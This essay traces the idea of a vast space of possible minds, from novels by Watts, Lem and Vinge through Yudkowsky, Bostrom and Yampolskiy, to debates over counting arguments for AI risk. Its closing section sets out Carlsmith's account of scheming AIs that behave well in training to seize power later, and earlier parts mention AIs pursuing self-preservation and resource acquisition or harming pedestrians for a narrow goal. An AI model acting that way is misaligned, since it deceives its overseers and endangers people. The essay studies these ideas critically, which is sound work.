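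Watts doesn't claim to have proved the premise of *Blindsight*. He calls the novel a thought experiment and "nothing more", and writes that people who believe the benefits of consciousness outweigh its drawbacks are "probably right", and that he hopes they are. Bear (2011), in *Best SFF Novels of the Decade*, could think of only one other novel bold enough to suggest that consciousness is self-destructive, Kurt Vonnegut's *Galápagos*. *Blindsight* is valuable because it makes readers explain what consciousness is for, when most people assume that any sufficiently intelligent creature must have it. If a mind requires experience, the novel's alien scramblers wouldn't have minds, however intelligent they were.

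### Minds that nobody can explain

Readers can understand the scramblers because Watts explains them. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem wanted an alien that no explanation would fit, which was harder to write because he could describe it only in human words. In *Solaris* (1961), he therefore described the people who try to explain the alien and fail.

In Stanisław Lem's *Solaris*, an ocean covers nearly all of a planet that orbits two suns. The orbit should be unstable, but the ocean somehow keeps it steady. The ocean also builds vast structures that eventually collapse, some of which imitate nearby objects. Scientists have studied it for generations. According to Culture.pl's *Stanisław Lem, Solaris*, Lem summarises the history of their invented discipline, including early theories that the ocean was only a "prebiological formation". The research station's library is full of conflicting theories.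 Scientists can't test them by experiment, because the ocean never responds the same way twice. It may react violently to a signal once and then ignore it.

After the scientists bombard the ocean with X-rays, each of them wakes to find a visitor from his past. The psychologist Kris Kelvin's visitor is Harey, who killed herself years earlier after a quarrel with him. She has at least some of Harey's memories, but the buttons on her dress don't open, as if someone had copied the dress from a memory of how it looked. The ocean can evidently read human minds in detail, but the humans can't tell whether the visitors are a gift, a punishment, an experiment or something like a reflex. In the end Kelvin wonders whether the ocean might be an imperfect god.

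*Solaris* partly answers Davidson's doubt about minds we could never interpret. The planet's steady orbit and the visitors are reasons to suspect a mind, even though nobody can translate anything the ocean does. These reasons are not conclusive, because bees build regular hexagons without planning them, and the ocean might produce copies of people as unthinkingly as a mirror produces reflections.

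Lem was annoyed when readers treated the ocean as a device for exploring human guilt. In *Lem at Amazon*, on his official site Lem.pl, he complains that the director Andrei Tarkovsky left the planet out of his film and made *Crime and Punishment* instead. Scholars have mostly accepted that the ocean is mysterious. Rieger (2022), in *The “alien” alien in Stanislaw Lem’s Solaris*, calls Lem's creation an "'alien' alien", and Doubinsky (2022) recommends admitting from the start that no interpretation will be fully satisfying. Istvan Csicsery-Ronay's 1985 essay "The Book Is the Alien" compares readers' struggles with the novel to the scientists' struggles with the ocean.

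Geier (1992), in *Stanislaw Lem's Fantastic Ocean*, starts from the fact that people can refer to things they don't perceive, such as a friend who has moved to another city or an event they know only from the news. In the same way, the phrase "the ocean of Solaris" can refer to something that no one understands. This is enough for Lem to report the ocean's effects in ordinary language without explaining its reasons, just as astronomers could name and track comets before they knew what comets were.

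*His Master's Voice* (1968) applies the same method to a message. Scientists detect a stream of neutrinos from space that repeats exactly, and the American government gathers experts in the Nevada desert to decode it. They use part of it as a recipe for a jelly-like substance. Peter Hogarth, the mathematician who narrates the book, proves that the signal has a particular mathematical form. The signal also seems to make the chemical reactions that lead to life slightly more likely. But the experts never discover what it means, or whether anyone sent it. Hogarth compares their partial success to ants finding a dead philosopher and making good use of him.

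The case illustrates how someone could use a signal without understanding it. Someone who finds a roll of punched paper from a player piano could use it as wrapping paper, or feed it into some other machine and get a result, and never suspect that it was music. Being able to use part of a message is therefore poor evidence of having read it correctly.

The scientists in Lem's *Solaris* fail to understand the ocean because Lem decided that they would. Their century of failed theories is also what we would expect if the ocean were merely hard to understand, and nobody in the novel can tell whether it is that or permanently unintelligible. The novel can make a permanently unintelligible mind seem plausible, but it can't show that one exists, just as Stapledon's description of stars with minds doesn't show that stars think.

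Vernor Vinge recalled that after he sold the editor John W. Campbell a story about a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence, he proposed one about an enhanced human. Campbell told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. Vinge, who later wrote a famous 1993 essay on superhuman intelligence, came to agree. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the laws of nature allow greater intelligence further from the centre of the galaxy. Godlike minds called Powers live in the outermost region, while the human characters stay further in. Scholars known as applied theologians study the Powers from a distance. Most Powers stop communicating with lesser beings after a few years. One deals with humans through a man it has reassembled from old remains.

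In Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, readers see what the superhuman Powers do but hardly ever what they think, so Vinge doesn't have to invent superhuman thoughts. But the plot needs a villain, and the Blight, a hostile Power, wants to spread, enslave others and destroy its enemies, as any human conqueror might. When a writer doesn't describe what a mind is thinking, readers probably assume the nearest human motive, and a story with a battle in it encourages them to.

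In *Golem XIV*, published in full in 1981, Lem took the risk of letting a superhuman machine speak for itself. The American military builds the computer to plan strategy, but it loses interest in war and lectures to scientists instead. Lem surrounds the lectures with notes by human editors, who warn that Golem has no personality and puts one on for its listeners' benefit. Golem says it has to simplify, so readers can attribute any weakness in the lectures to the limits of its audience. It mainly argues that organisms exist only to pass on the genetic code and that evolution's designs have become worse since the first algae. Lem had been developing this view in his own essays.

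Golem also describes a map of possible minds in which intelligence comes in zones with gaps between them, and a mind in one zone can't understand those above it. To cross a gap, a mind has to rebuild itself without knowing whether it will survive. Locke, by contrast, had expected an unbroken series of steps above humans, though neither he nor Lem had any evidence about what lies there. Eventually Golem stops answering, and the editors can't tell whether it has crossed into the next zone or destroyed itself in the attempt.

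## How writers on AI risk adopted the picture in the 2000s

In March 1993, a year after *A Fire Upon the Deep* came out, Vinge wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay on real superhuman minds, for a NASA symposium. Vinge (1993) predicted that people would create an intelligence greater than their own within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity because he thought people's models of the world would stop working at that point.

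Vinge distinguished two ways in which a mind could surpass ours, though he did not draw a map of minds. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like ours that runs faster. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards would have nearly two years to plan an escape for every minute of the guards' time. "Strong superhumanity" is a difference of kind, which Vinge found hard to describe. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would reach any human insight, and suggested that the result might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired first. In Sloman's terms, rewiring changes a mind's architecture, which extra speed leaves intact.

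Vinge also thought that a mind's origin might affect its motives. Evolution has made humans treat competition as deadly, so he suggested that a creature built from scratch could be much kinder than an enhanced human with "a kernel based on fang and talon".

### What an AI might do if you punched it

Yudkowsky (2001) started from a similar thought in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which he wrote at the Singularity Institute, a small American non-profit, to explain how to build AI that helps people and does not harm them. He called anthropomorphic thinking "the curse of futurists". He argued that humans were the only intelligent beings our ancestors met, so we evolved to predict other minds by assuming that they work like ours, and we do this even when the other mind is not human.

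His main example is a punch in the nose. A person who gets punched feels a rush of adrenaline and makes a fist before thinking. An AI without those reflexes would notice that something bad had happened and look for a way to keep it from happening again. If it knew little about people, it might decide not to stand in the same place next time. If it knew that people usually act for reasons, it might ask whether the punch was necessary, and whether it should punch itself in the nose every so often.

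To hit back, the AI would first have to work out that the attacker meant harm, that two beings can be enemies, and that hitting someone can change what they and others do later. Yudkowsky thought that inventing retaliation from nothing would take "incredible genius". People don't have to invent it, because they inherited the reflex from ancestors who suffered fewer attacks by hitting back.

He then imagines an AI that needs 512 gigabytes of memory to control a city's traffic. Somebody who hates the AI removes one gigabyte. The AI would see an obstacle to reducing congestion, but would have no particular reason to think anyone was attacking *it*. The idea of a self that others can love or hate is part of human social life, and a traffic controller might never need it.

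An AI that lacks human spite may also lack human restraint. A footnote gives the example of an AI that cares only about traffic, which might start running over pedestrians to keep the cars moving. It would do this because it had never occurred to it that running people over is bad, not because it was a fanatic.

These examples assume an AI that starts almost blank. Yudkowsky conceded that a real one would probably have read on the internet about people hitting back. Today's language models are far from blank, since they first learn to imitate human writing, and one of them might answer an insult much as a person would without having any of the same reflexes. So Yudkowsky gives a good reason to think a mind *could* lack the urge to retaliate, but whether a particular AI lacks it depends on how people make it.

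In 2001 he often cited the difference between humans and AIs as a reason for optimism. He called selfishness an evolved trait and considered it absurd to expect AIs to rebel as oppressed people do.

### Bostrom's map of ways to live

Bostrom was even more optimistic about what lay beyond the human region. *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom 2005), an essay that first appeared in 2003, explains transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. It includes a figure titled "The Space of Possible Modes of Being", which shows the modes accessible to animals, humans, transhumans (moderately enhanced people) and posthumans, whose capacities would be far greater. A mode of being is a way of living, feeling and thinking, so each point in the figure represents a kind of life rather than a design for a mind.

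Bostrom wrote that human lives "presumably" cover only a tiny part of this space. He pointed to the animals that sense sonar, magnetism or electricity, and to chimpanzees, which cannot understand human ambitions or philosophy. He suggested that people may be equally unable to understand a posthuman's concerns, and compared this limit to our inability to picture a sphere in 200 dimensions, or to read and perfectly remember every book in the Library of Congress. Those are limits of brainpower, so he did not need to assume that posthumans would have thoughts that no sentence could express. He also wondered whether philosophers have failed to settle the big questions because humans are not clever enough, which is close to McGinn's explanation of the mind-body problem.

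The examples show that other ways of living exist or could exist, but not what fraction of the total is human. The drawing is not to scale, according to its caption. Bostrom's main point was that some of the unexplored parts might be extremely valuable and that people should try to reach them, not that the human region is small.

He also answered the worry that this would mean giving up human values. He took from David Lewis the theory that you value whatever you would want to want if you were thinking clearly and knew it firsthand. By this test, people alive today might already value some posthuman ways of living that they cannot yet appreciate.

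### Why human minds lie close together

Yudkowsky, unlike Bostrom, explained why humans should occupy a small region, using an argument from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. He gave one version in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) and another in a draft chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky 2006).

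Suppose that an adaptation needs ten parts, that a different gene produces each part, and that half the members of the species carry each gene. If the genes are independent, the share of the species that has all ten is

(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024

In the 2002 version, an eye needs five genes and a fifth of the population carries each, so only 1 in 3,125 has a complete eye. Nearly everyone else carries a few useless pieces.

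Evolution has to build complicated machinery step by step. Gene A spreads first because it is useful by itself. Once almost everyone has A, a gene B that works only alongside A becomes useful and spreads too. By the time the species has all the parts, nearly every member has them. One robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. In the same way, Yudkowsky argued, human brains share their complicated machinery and differ mostly in small adjustments to it. He cited evidence that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions. Psychologists still dispute how uniform the expressions are.

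The argument is strong for inherited machinery, but it allows more variety than it first seems to. A species can share the genes for two different machines and for a switch that determines which one develops. Honeybee queens and workers have very different bodies and behaviour, yet a female larva can usually become either, depending on what it eats. People also build machinery by learning. Reading requires many skills that work together, and for most of history most people could not read.

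The argument also depends on sexual reproduction, which reshuffles genes in every generation and so breaks up rare combinations. An engineer who copies a program copies all of its parts together, even unusual ones, so two AI designs have no similar reason to resemble each other. But none of this shows how far other minds are from ours, because the minds of one species could be tightly clustered and still have many close neighbours.

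Yudkowsky argued that minds could lie much further away, and supported this by comparing evolution with engineers. DNA has 64 three-letter groups but needs to code for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so some groups are spare. He argued that evolution could not give a spare group a new meaning, because the change would alter almost every protein in the body at once, while a designer could change all the affected places together. He overstated the case, since many organisms, including humans, read one of the stop signals as a 21st amino acid in certain places. His general point still holds, and it explains why a valley on Wright's landscape that stops a species need not stop an engineer.

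Yudkowsky acknowledged how little anyone knew about this wider region. He looked forward to a Copernican revolution in which cognitive science would treat humans as "a noncentral special case", but wrote that the science was not ready for it, because drawing a curve takes more than two points and so far we have only one, the human mind.

### Yudkowsky's two maps

In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a map of mind design space. He described a different map in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, which he posted online in June 2008. The table shows both alongside Bostrom's figure.

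| | Bostrom's figure | Yudkowsky's 2006 map | Yudkowsky's 2008 map |
|---|---|---|---|
| A point is | A way of living, feeling and thinking | A design for a mind | A design for a mind |
| Humans are | One of four labelled groups | A tiny circle in one corner | A tiny dot |
| The regions beyond humans are | Transhuman and posthuman | All biological life, then all other minds | Transhuman, then posthuman, then all other minds |
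| Animals are | A group of their own | With humans, inside biological life | Not mentioned |
| Outside the map is | Not mentioned | Every optimization process that is not a mind | Every optimization process that is not a mind |

The 2006 map groups minds by origin. An octopus is in the same small circle as a person because evolution on Earth produced both, and an AI is outside it even if it talks like a person. Taken literally, the circle also includes petunias, though Yudkowsky presumably meant only living things that have minds.

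The 2008 map sorts minds by what a human could become. Transhuman minds might be much smarter than ours but would still be people "as we understand people", and posthuman minds are whatever transhumans might grow into. The rest of the sphere holds minds too odd to be posthuman, and Yudkowsky gives certain AIs as an example. An octopus seems to belong there too, since it could hardly be a later stage of a person. A reader commenting on the post asked where cats would go, and pointed out that their brains share several structures with ours.

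In both of Yudkowsky's maps, the space of minds lies within a larger space of optimization processes, which are systems that hit small targets in large search spaces. Natural selection is one, since only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange an animal's atoms would make a working animal, but Yudkowsky did not count it as a mind. He was unsure about AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Another reader complained that he had not explained what separates a mind from other optimization processes. He had given only examples, so the boundary of his map is no clearer than those Yampolskiy and Doyle drew.

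The 2008 map uses the same labels as Bostrom's figure, but this doesn't show that one came from the other, because transhumanists used these terms widely. Yudkowsky had already defined "transhuman" in his 2001 glossary. In 2008 he called the map "one of my standard diagrams" and gave no source.

Yudkowsky concluded that people should avoid claims about what all minds do or what no minds do, and he supported this by counting the minds that a trillion bits could specify. Bostrom had used a similar picture to encourage people to explore the space.

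### The petunia

In both 2006 and 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that two AI designs could have less in common than a person has with a petunia. He pointed out that people and petunias share ATP synthase, a tiny rotating machine that produces the molecule cells use to carry energy, while two AI designs might have no such part in common. ATP synthase is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria, and has barely changed in two billion years, because so many other genes have come to depend on it that a change would stop them working properly.

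A commenter under the 2008 post agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but rejected this argument. The commenter wrote that ATP synthase is a building block, and that life makes very different things from the same blocks, as children do with Lego. Nearly every English document contains the word "the", the commenter added, but this does not make *Hamlet* more like an English restaurant menu than an English novel is like a Russian one. Another reader defended Yudkowsky, arguing that evolution locks old parts in place while AI designers can throw them out, so AIs need not form a natural class as living things do.

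The objection seems right that similarity depends on what is being compared. A person is chemically close to a petunia but has abilities much closer to those of a chess program, which can at least compare plans. The reply is right that ancestry limits living things in a way that it doesn't limit machines. Yudkowsky claimed only that two AI designs *might* differ more than a person and a petunia do, and the objection doesn't rule that out. The AI systems that companies have built are far more alike, since most large language models share a basic design and learn from overlapping collections of text.

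### How people pictured God and a computer

Yudkowsky thought that people would treat AIs as human even after agreeing that AIs are nothing like humans. He supported this with an experiment from Barrett and Keil's *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity* (1996), which tested whether people's everyday idea of God matches what they say they believe.

They recruited 52 students of many religions and none. In a questionnaire, 17 of 18 students agreed that God can do several mental activities at once, and nobody placed God in only one location at a time. The students also listened to eight short stories. In one, a boy gets his leg trapped between rocks in a river and prays. When he begins, God is answering another prayer in another part of the world, and "before long" God pushes a rock aside.

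After each story, the students had about two seconds per statement to decide whether the story had included it. Some statements concerned plain facts, such as whether the boy was swimming alone. Others described God as having human limits, for example that he had just finished answering another prayer when he helped the boy. The stories never included these, so the right answer was always no. The students answered correctly on 86.2% of the plain facts but only 38.8% of the statements about God.

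Barrett and Keil then replaced God with a computer called Uncomp for a separate group of 15 students. They told the students that in the year 4093, pairs of microscopic disks cover every square centimetre of the Earth. One disk in each pair senses and the other acts. The disks never move, the computer has no central processor, and it can do many things in many places at once. Fourteen students made no mistakes in a quiz on this description, and the other made one. The students still got only 49.1% of the statements about Uncomp right, against 81.5% of the plain facts. Some remembered Uncomp moving in the stories.

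Yudkowsky took the key result to be that people still picture an AI as human even when they consciously believe it is not like one. This fairly summarizes the computer group's results, but the wording of the stories may have contributed to them. "Before long" naturally suggests that God dealt with one prayer and then the next. Barrett and Keil tested whether the wording was to blame by asking another group to think about God's abilities before hearing the stories. That group was more accurate, at 47.3%, which suggests that the errors came partly from the students' own ideas. Barrett and Keil also warned that Uncomp was not a proper substitute for God, since it was physical and new to the students. The students may have fallen back on a human picture because the description was too complicated to use quickly.

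The students gave God and Uncomp human limits, such as having to be in one place or attend to one thing at a time. Yudkowsky worried most that people would give AIs human motives, such as a desire for revenge, and the experiment did not test for that.

Later research on religion gives some support for the wider pattern. Heiphetz, Lane and colleagues (2016) reviewed studies from several fields and concluded that adults clearly distinguish God's mind from human minds when asked directly, but much less clearly in their implicit responses. In *Attributes of God* (2016), participants were more willing to attribute human psychological traits to God than human bodily ones. If people treat AIs the same way, an AI's lack of a body would not prevent the mistake. But these studies are about God, whom many participants had heard described as a person since childhood.

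### From a warning to a premise about danger

Campbell and Nagel had already warned against imagining alien minds as human, Campbell because he wanted better stories and Nagel because he wanted a better account of consciousness. Yudkowsky's chapter made the warning part of an argument about catastrophe. A magazine artist who draws a giant insect lusting after a woman wrongly gives it human desires, which is harmless. An engineer who switches on a very powerful AI, confident that anything so intelligent will be kind, makes the same sort of mistake with much worse consequences.

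Yudkowsky did not argue that AIs would be hostile because they would be alien. He argued that what an AI does depends on its goals, and he used the name "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake" for the mistake of assuming that an AI will do something because it can. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it may not want to. "A powerful AI could wipe out humanity, so it will" makes the same mistake, and so does "a powerful AI could cure diseases, so it will".

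Yudkowsky's idea of an optimization process explains how people can predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. Suppose a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive at the airport, because you know where your friend is trying to go. A very capable AI would also be hard to predict step by step, and people who didn't know its goal couldn't predict the outcome either.

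Yudkowsky thought people should respond as bridge engineers do. Engineers cannot say whether an arbitrary heap of steel will support a 30-ton truck, but they can design a particular bridge, with a margin for error, and show that it will. Likewise, people would have to pick out one AI design that they had good reason to expect would have beneficial effects. He feared that researchers would instead pile up algorithms that happened to work, without understanding the whole, and hope for the best. Training large neural networks today is closer to this than to building a bridge.

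Yudkowsky also explained how someone can notice the mistake of giving an alien human goals and then repeat it. If told that a giant insect would prefer other insects, the magazine artist might reply that advanced aliens could alter themselves to enjoy soft skin. But an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to *want* to like soft skin unless it already has human taste. Many people make a similar argument about AI when they say that a clever enough machine would see that its goals were silly and change them. By the same reasoning, a machine would judge a proposed change by the goals it has now. Yudkowsky compared this to being offered a pill that would make him enjoy murder, which he would refuse because he doesn't want people to die.

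The pill example is persuasive for a mind with clear and settled goals, but people's goals are often less settled and can conflict with each other. A smoker may wish to stop wanting cigarettes, and someone brought up to despise foreigners may come to be ashamed of it. The example therefore shows only that intelligence by itself gives a mind no reason to replace its goals with ours, not that every mind would keep the goals it started with.

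### Who had read whom

Sloman, Dennett and Minsky had all written about the variety of minds before Yudkowsky did, but the reference lists support a narrower claim than that he took the picture from them.

Vinge cited Minsky's *The Society of Mind* and expected a strongly superhuman intelligence to be a society of very competent parts. He also cited Stapledon's *Star Maker*, in a remark about the days when writers could place such fantasies millions of years in the future. He did not mention Sloman, and he mentioned Dennett only as an editor of the collection that reprinted Searle's paper on the Chinese room.

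Yudkowsky's 2001 reference list includes Tooby and Cosmides but not Sloman, Dennett or Minsky. His 2002 list includes Tooby and Cosmides, Vinge, and Minsky's 1994 article "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?", but not Sloman or Dennett. It also omits the essay in which Minsky argued that aliens would think much as we do, which would have been an obvious view to argue against. It does include *Climbing Mount Improbable* by the biologist Richard Dawkins, which has a chapter on Raup's space of shells. The book may be a source of the idea of a map with mostly empty regions, but we can't tell from a reference list what Yudkowsky took from it.

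Yudkowsky drew his account of why humans cluster from evolutionary psychology, as he says himself. He may have heard Sloman's phrase in conversation, but no citation in these reference lists shows that he did. Yampolskiy combined the two lines of work in print in 2014, starting from Sloman's chapter and borrowing Yudkowsky's map.

The link between Yudkowsky and Bostrom is much better documented. In 2001, Yudkowsky cited Bostrom's work on existential risks. Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 book that includes Yudkowsky's chapter, and Yudkowsky thanked him for comments on the draft. Bostrom's 2012 paper "The Superintelligent Will" quotes Yudkowsky's passage about the magazine covers.

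### Hannah Arendt, Benny Hill and the axis of goals

In that paper, Bostrom argued for a human cluster by comparing Arendt's brain with Hill's, without appealing to genes. The comparison is more vivid than Yudkowsky's calculation but, unlike the calculation, gives no reason why the two brains should be alike.

Bostrom then proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind could be dim, brilliant or anything in between and still have "more or less any final goal". He took intelligence to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal to be something an agent wants for its own sake. Orthogonal lines meet at right angles, so the name suggests a map with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where a mind can move along either axis without moving along the other. On this view, a brilliant AI could want only to count the grains of sand on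 a beach, calculate the digits of pi for ever, or make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom had already used the paperclip example in 2003, the same year as his map of ways to live.

"More or less" allows for some exceptions. For instance, a very simple mind might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that wanted above all to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Earlier accounts of possible minds treated goals differently. Dennett ranked creatures without considering what they want, and Sloman treated motives as one part of an architecture among many. Stapledon's Great Brains come closest to Bostrom's idea, since they are enormously intelligent but can't work out what is worth caring about. It makes sense for a writer concerned with danger to single out goals, because an AI with different senses, memory and materials from ours might be no threat, while one that reasoned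 exactly as we do but wanted only paperclips could be a serious one.

The comparison of two brains is weak support for this particular axis, though. Arendt and Hill show that people with very similar brains can lead very different lives. Two soldiers on opposite sides of a war have the same kind of brain and may each want the other dead. A chess program has almost nothing in common with a human brain, but when it plays a person, each is trying to checkmate the other. Similar architecture is therefore only a rough guide to similar goals. Bostrom would need to add that human goals are also similar compared with the range of goals a mind could have. That is plausible, since nobody is known to care only about something like paperclips, and nearly everyone cares to some degree about food, company, status and their children.

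Bostrom thought that people might still predict an AI's goals if its designers had succeeded in giving it a particular goal, or if engineers had made it by copying a human brain, in which case it might inherit human motives. He argued that even without such knowledge, one could expect agents with very different final goals to share some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources.

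## What the size of the space does and does not prove

In a 2008 post, Yudkowsky warned readers against saying what all minds do or what no minds do. He considered only minds that could be specified in a trillion bits or less, which is 125 gigabytes. There are 2^1,000,000,000,000 strings of a trillion bits, a number about 301 billion digits long. He reasoned that any claim about all minds has that many chances to be false, and any claim that at least one mind has some feature has that many chances to be true.

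The number overcounts minds, because most strings would do nothing intelligent and many would describe the same mind. This hardly matters, since a far smaller number would make the same point. A more serious problem is that many of the strings may not be chances at all.

### Claims that no number of minds can refute

No mind can beat a perfect player at noughts and crosses, because a player who makes no mistakes never loses. By Yudkowsky's reckoning, this claim has 2^1,000,000,000,000 chances to be false, and the claim that at least one mind can beat the perfect player has as many chances to be true. Even so, no mind can beat that player, however many minds the space contains.

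"All minds feel anger" is a different kind of claim. People feel anger because of how their ancestors lived, and most definitions of a mind don't require it, so a designer could presumably leave it out. Yudkowsky's warning applies well here. But a single mind without anger would refute the claim, so the size of the space adds little to the argument. It is mainly useful as a reminder of how few of the alternatives anyone has examined.

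Other claims about all minds follow from the definition of a mind or of the space. For example, no mind in the trillion-bit space starts out knowing the results of two trillion coin flips that follow no pattern, because the list wouldn't fit.

Yudkowsky limited his claim about existence to "almost any" property that is logically consistent, so he would presumably accept all these exceptions. But people often can't tell which properties are consistent with each other. Sloman suspected that some human weaknesses unavoidably result from human strengths. If he was right, a mind with all the strengths and none of the weaknesses is as impossible as a winning strategy against the perfect player, even though its description sounds consistent.

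A mind in this space may also have no practical importance, because the trillion-bit limit applies to the length of its description, not to how long it takes to think. A program a few pages long, well within the limit, could play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end, but it would take far longer than the current age of the universe to make its first move.

### A million designs

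Counting possible minds also doesn't show which ones to expect. Suppose there are a million possible designs, and ten of them, or 0.001%, are human-like. Suppose also that the next mind people build has a 90% chance of being one of those ten, perhaps because builders copy human brains. Each human-like design then has a 9% chance, on average, of being the next one built. The other 999,990 designs share the remaining 10%, so each has an average chance of about one in 10 million.

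Someone who knew only that 0.001% of possible minds are human-like would expect the next mind to be strange, but someone who knew the process producing the minds would strongly expect a human-like one. A different process might never produce a human-like mind, and the share would still be 0.001%. A real example comes from biology, where human genomes are a Vanishing share of Dennett's Library of Mendel, yet human parents always have human babies.

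The strange designs in the toy case still matter if people build many minds. If they build 20, and each is an independent draw, the chance that all 20 are human-like is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The chance that at least one is strange is therefore about 88%.

### Whole numbers and the meaning of "most"

A reader of the 2008 post asked why anyone should believe that a space of all minds exists. Another replied that the space exists in the same sense as the set of whole numbers. Yampolskiy takes this almost literally, since he treats every mind as a program and every program as a number. To list all the minds, he would start with a number, check whether it encodes a mind, keep it if it does, and move on to the next. The list would eventually include every mind after the starting point.

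Yampolskiy extends the list of possible minds without end by changing a mind's favourite number, or by adding a delay after each step of its thinking, of one nanosecond for the first copy, two for the second, and so on. He concludes that human minds, of which there have been about 100 billion, are a "small constant size subset" of all possible minds.

As the list of possible minds gets longer, the share made up by any finite collection shrinks towards zero. This is true of 100 billion human minds, but Yampolskiy says it is also true of dogs, insects and animals in general. The result therefore doesn't show that human minds are unusual.

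Proportions in an infinite list also depend on its order. In the usual order, one whole number in ten ends in 7. If the list instead alternated between numbers that end in 7 and numbers that don't, it could still include every whole number exactly once, but half the numbers on it would end in 7. Whether "most" minds are strange could likewise depend on how someone lists them.

Giving every mind on the list an equal probability doesn't work either. If each had a probability of one in a billion, the first two billion would have a total probability of 200%. If each had a probability of zero, the total would be zero. So the probabilities have to be unequal, and someone has to choose a measure.

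A standard measure in computer science favours short programs. If a computer is fed random bits from coin flips, and no valid program is the beginning of another, a particular 10-bit program comes up about once in 2^10, or 1,024, tries, and a particular 30-bit program about once in a billion. This gives "most" a definite meaning, but that meaning depends on the programming language. In a language with a single short command for "think like a person", human minds would have a large share of the total weight. Switching languages changes each program's weight by at most a fixed factor, but the factor can be enormous.

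Having a finite space doesn't remove the problem. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, an essay from May 2026, illustrates this with a puzzle from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, at random. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "at random" means:

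- If you pick both ends of the chord at random on the circle, the chance is 1/3.
- If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles, the chance is 1/2.
- If you pick a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint, the chance is 1/4.

All three methods treat every option equally, but each defines the options differently. The essay compares this to a Mercator map, on which Greenland looks almost as large as Africa. Likewise, someone who sorts future AIs by their goals has chosen one way to divide them up, and the apparent share of dangerous AIs depends on that choice.

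### Reachable designs, distances and definitions

Builders of minds start from designs and data they already have rather than picking a trillion bits at random, so they can reach only part of the space, much as evolution can reach only some genomes. Karpathy describes a language model as a "shape shifter" that can imitate any region of its training text. Since people wrote most of that text, the model starts out behaving much like a person, even if it works differently inside.

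One reply is that builders can reach more designs as their tools improve, including some that evolution never could. Another is that a model can behave like a person for quite different reasons, as Shanahan says of chatbots. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on facts about how people build AI, not on the number of designs that nobody could build.

Yudkowsky's claim that two AI designs might differ more than a person and a petunia is hard to assess without an agreed distance between minds. Computer scientists can define the distance between two strings of bits as roughly the length of the shortest program that turns one into the other. This measure sensibly puts a mind very close to a copy with a different favourite number, but it puts Braitenberg's coward and aggressor just as close, because they differ only in which wire goes where. There is also no general way to calculate it.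 Yampolskiy suggests measuring the complexity of a mind's design by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string, and notes that there is no general way to calculate that either.

The size of the space also depends on the definition of a mind, which Doyle made broad enough to include a soda machine. Yudkowsky foresaw that people could misuse definitions to protect a claim about all minds, by refusing to call any counterexample a mind. He was right to object, because refusing to call a machine a mind doesn't make it any safer.

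Someone worried about AI could drop the word "mind" and talk about any system that can plan better than people. That seems a good reply, since the danger doesn't depend on the word. But it also makes the space smaller and more uniform. Every system in it can plan, so we could safely generalise about whatever planning requires.

### Counting goals instead of minds

In the 2020s the argument moved from minds in general to the goals that training might give an AI. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines whether an AI might behave well in training in order to gain power later, which Carlsmith calls scheming. He estimated a 25% probability of scheming if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme.

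The standard method is stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numerical settings in small steps so that it scores better. Suppose the developers reward a network for collecting gold coins during each training episode. Carlsmith describes several kinds of network that would score well:

- One wants to collect gold coins during the episode.
- One wants something else that nearly always goes with collecting them.
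- One wants the reward itself.
- One wants something beyond the episode, and collects coins because doing well now will help it get that later. This is the schemer.

The first three need fairly specific goals, but a schemer's goal could be almost anything, so there are many more possible schemers. According to the "strict counting argument", training will therefore probably produce one.

Carlsmith doesn't rely on this version because it ignores how strongly training selects. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, but factories still build cars. Carlsmith also imagines Bob, who lives in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the ratio is a poor guide to where he will eat.

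Carlsmith then supposes that there are 2^100 schemer-like goals, or about 10^30, for every other goal. If each step of training can rule out half of the remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome these odds. A very large model might go through a million steps, so this would take 0.01% of its training. But a step can rule out schemers only if they do worse in some way, and a good schemer gets the same answers right. Carlsmith hopes that scheming puts a model at a disadvantage, since a schemer has to use some of its computing to work out how to deceive.

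Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy counting argument", which holds that there are many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to rule it out. He calls this argument "unprincipled and informal". He also notes that the space of goals seems infinite, so strictly speaking it needs a measure rather than a count.

### The addition test

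In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn to add. There are 100 million pairs of four-digit numbers, if we include those that start with zeros, and 19,999 possible sums. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of these problems. The number of ways to answer all 100 million problems while getting those 992 right has about 430 million digits, and nearly all of those ways give wrong answers to the rest. Counting alone would therefore lead us to expect the network to memorise its examples and fail on new ones. But networks trained on this task learned to answer new problems.

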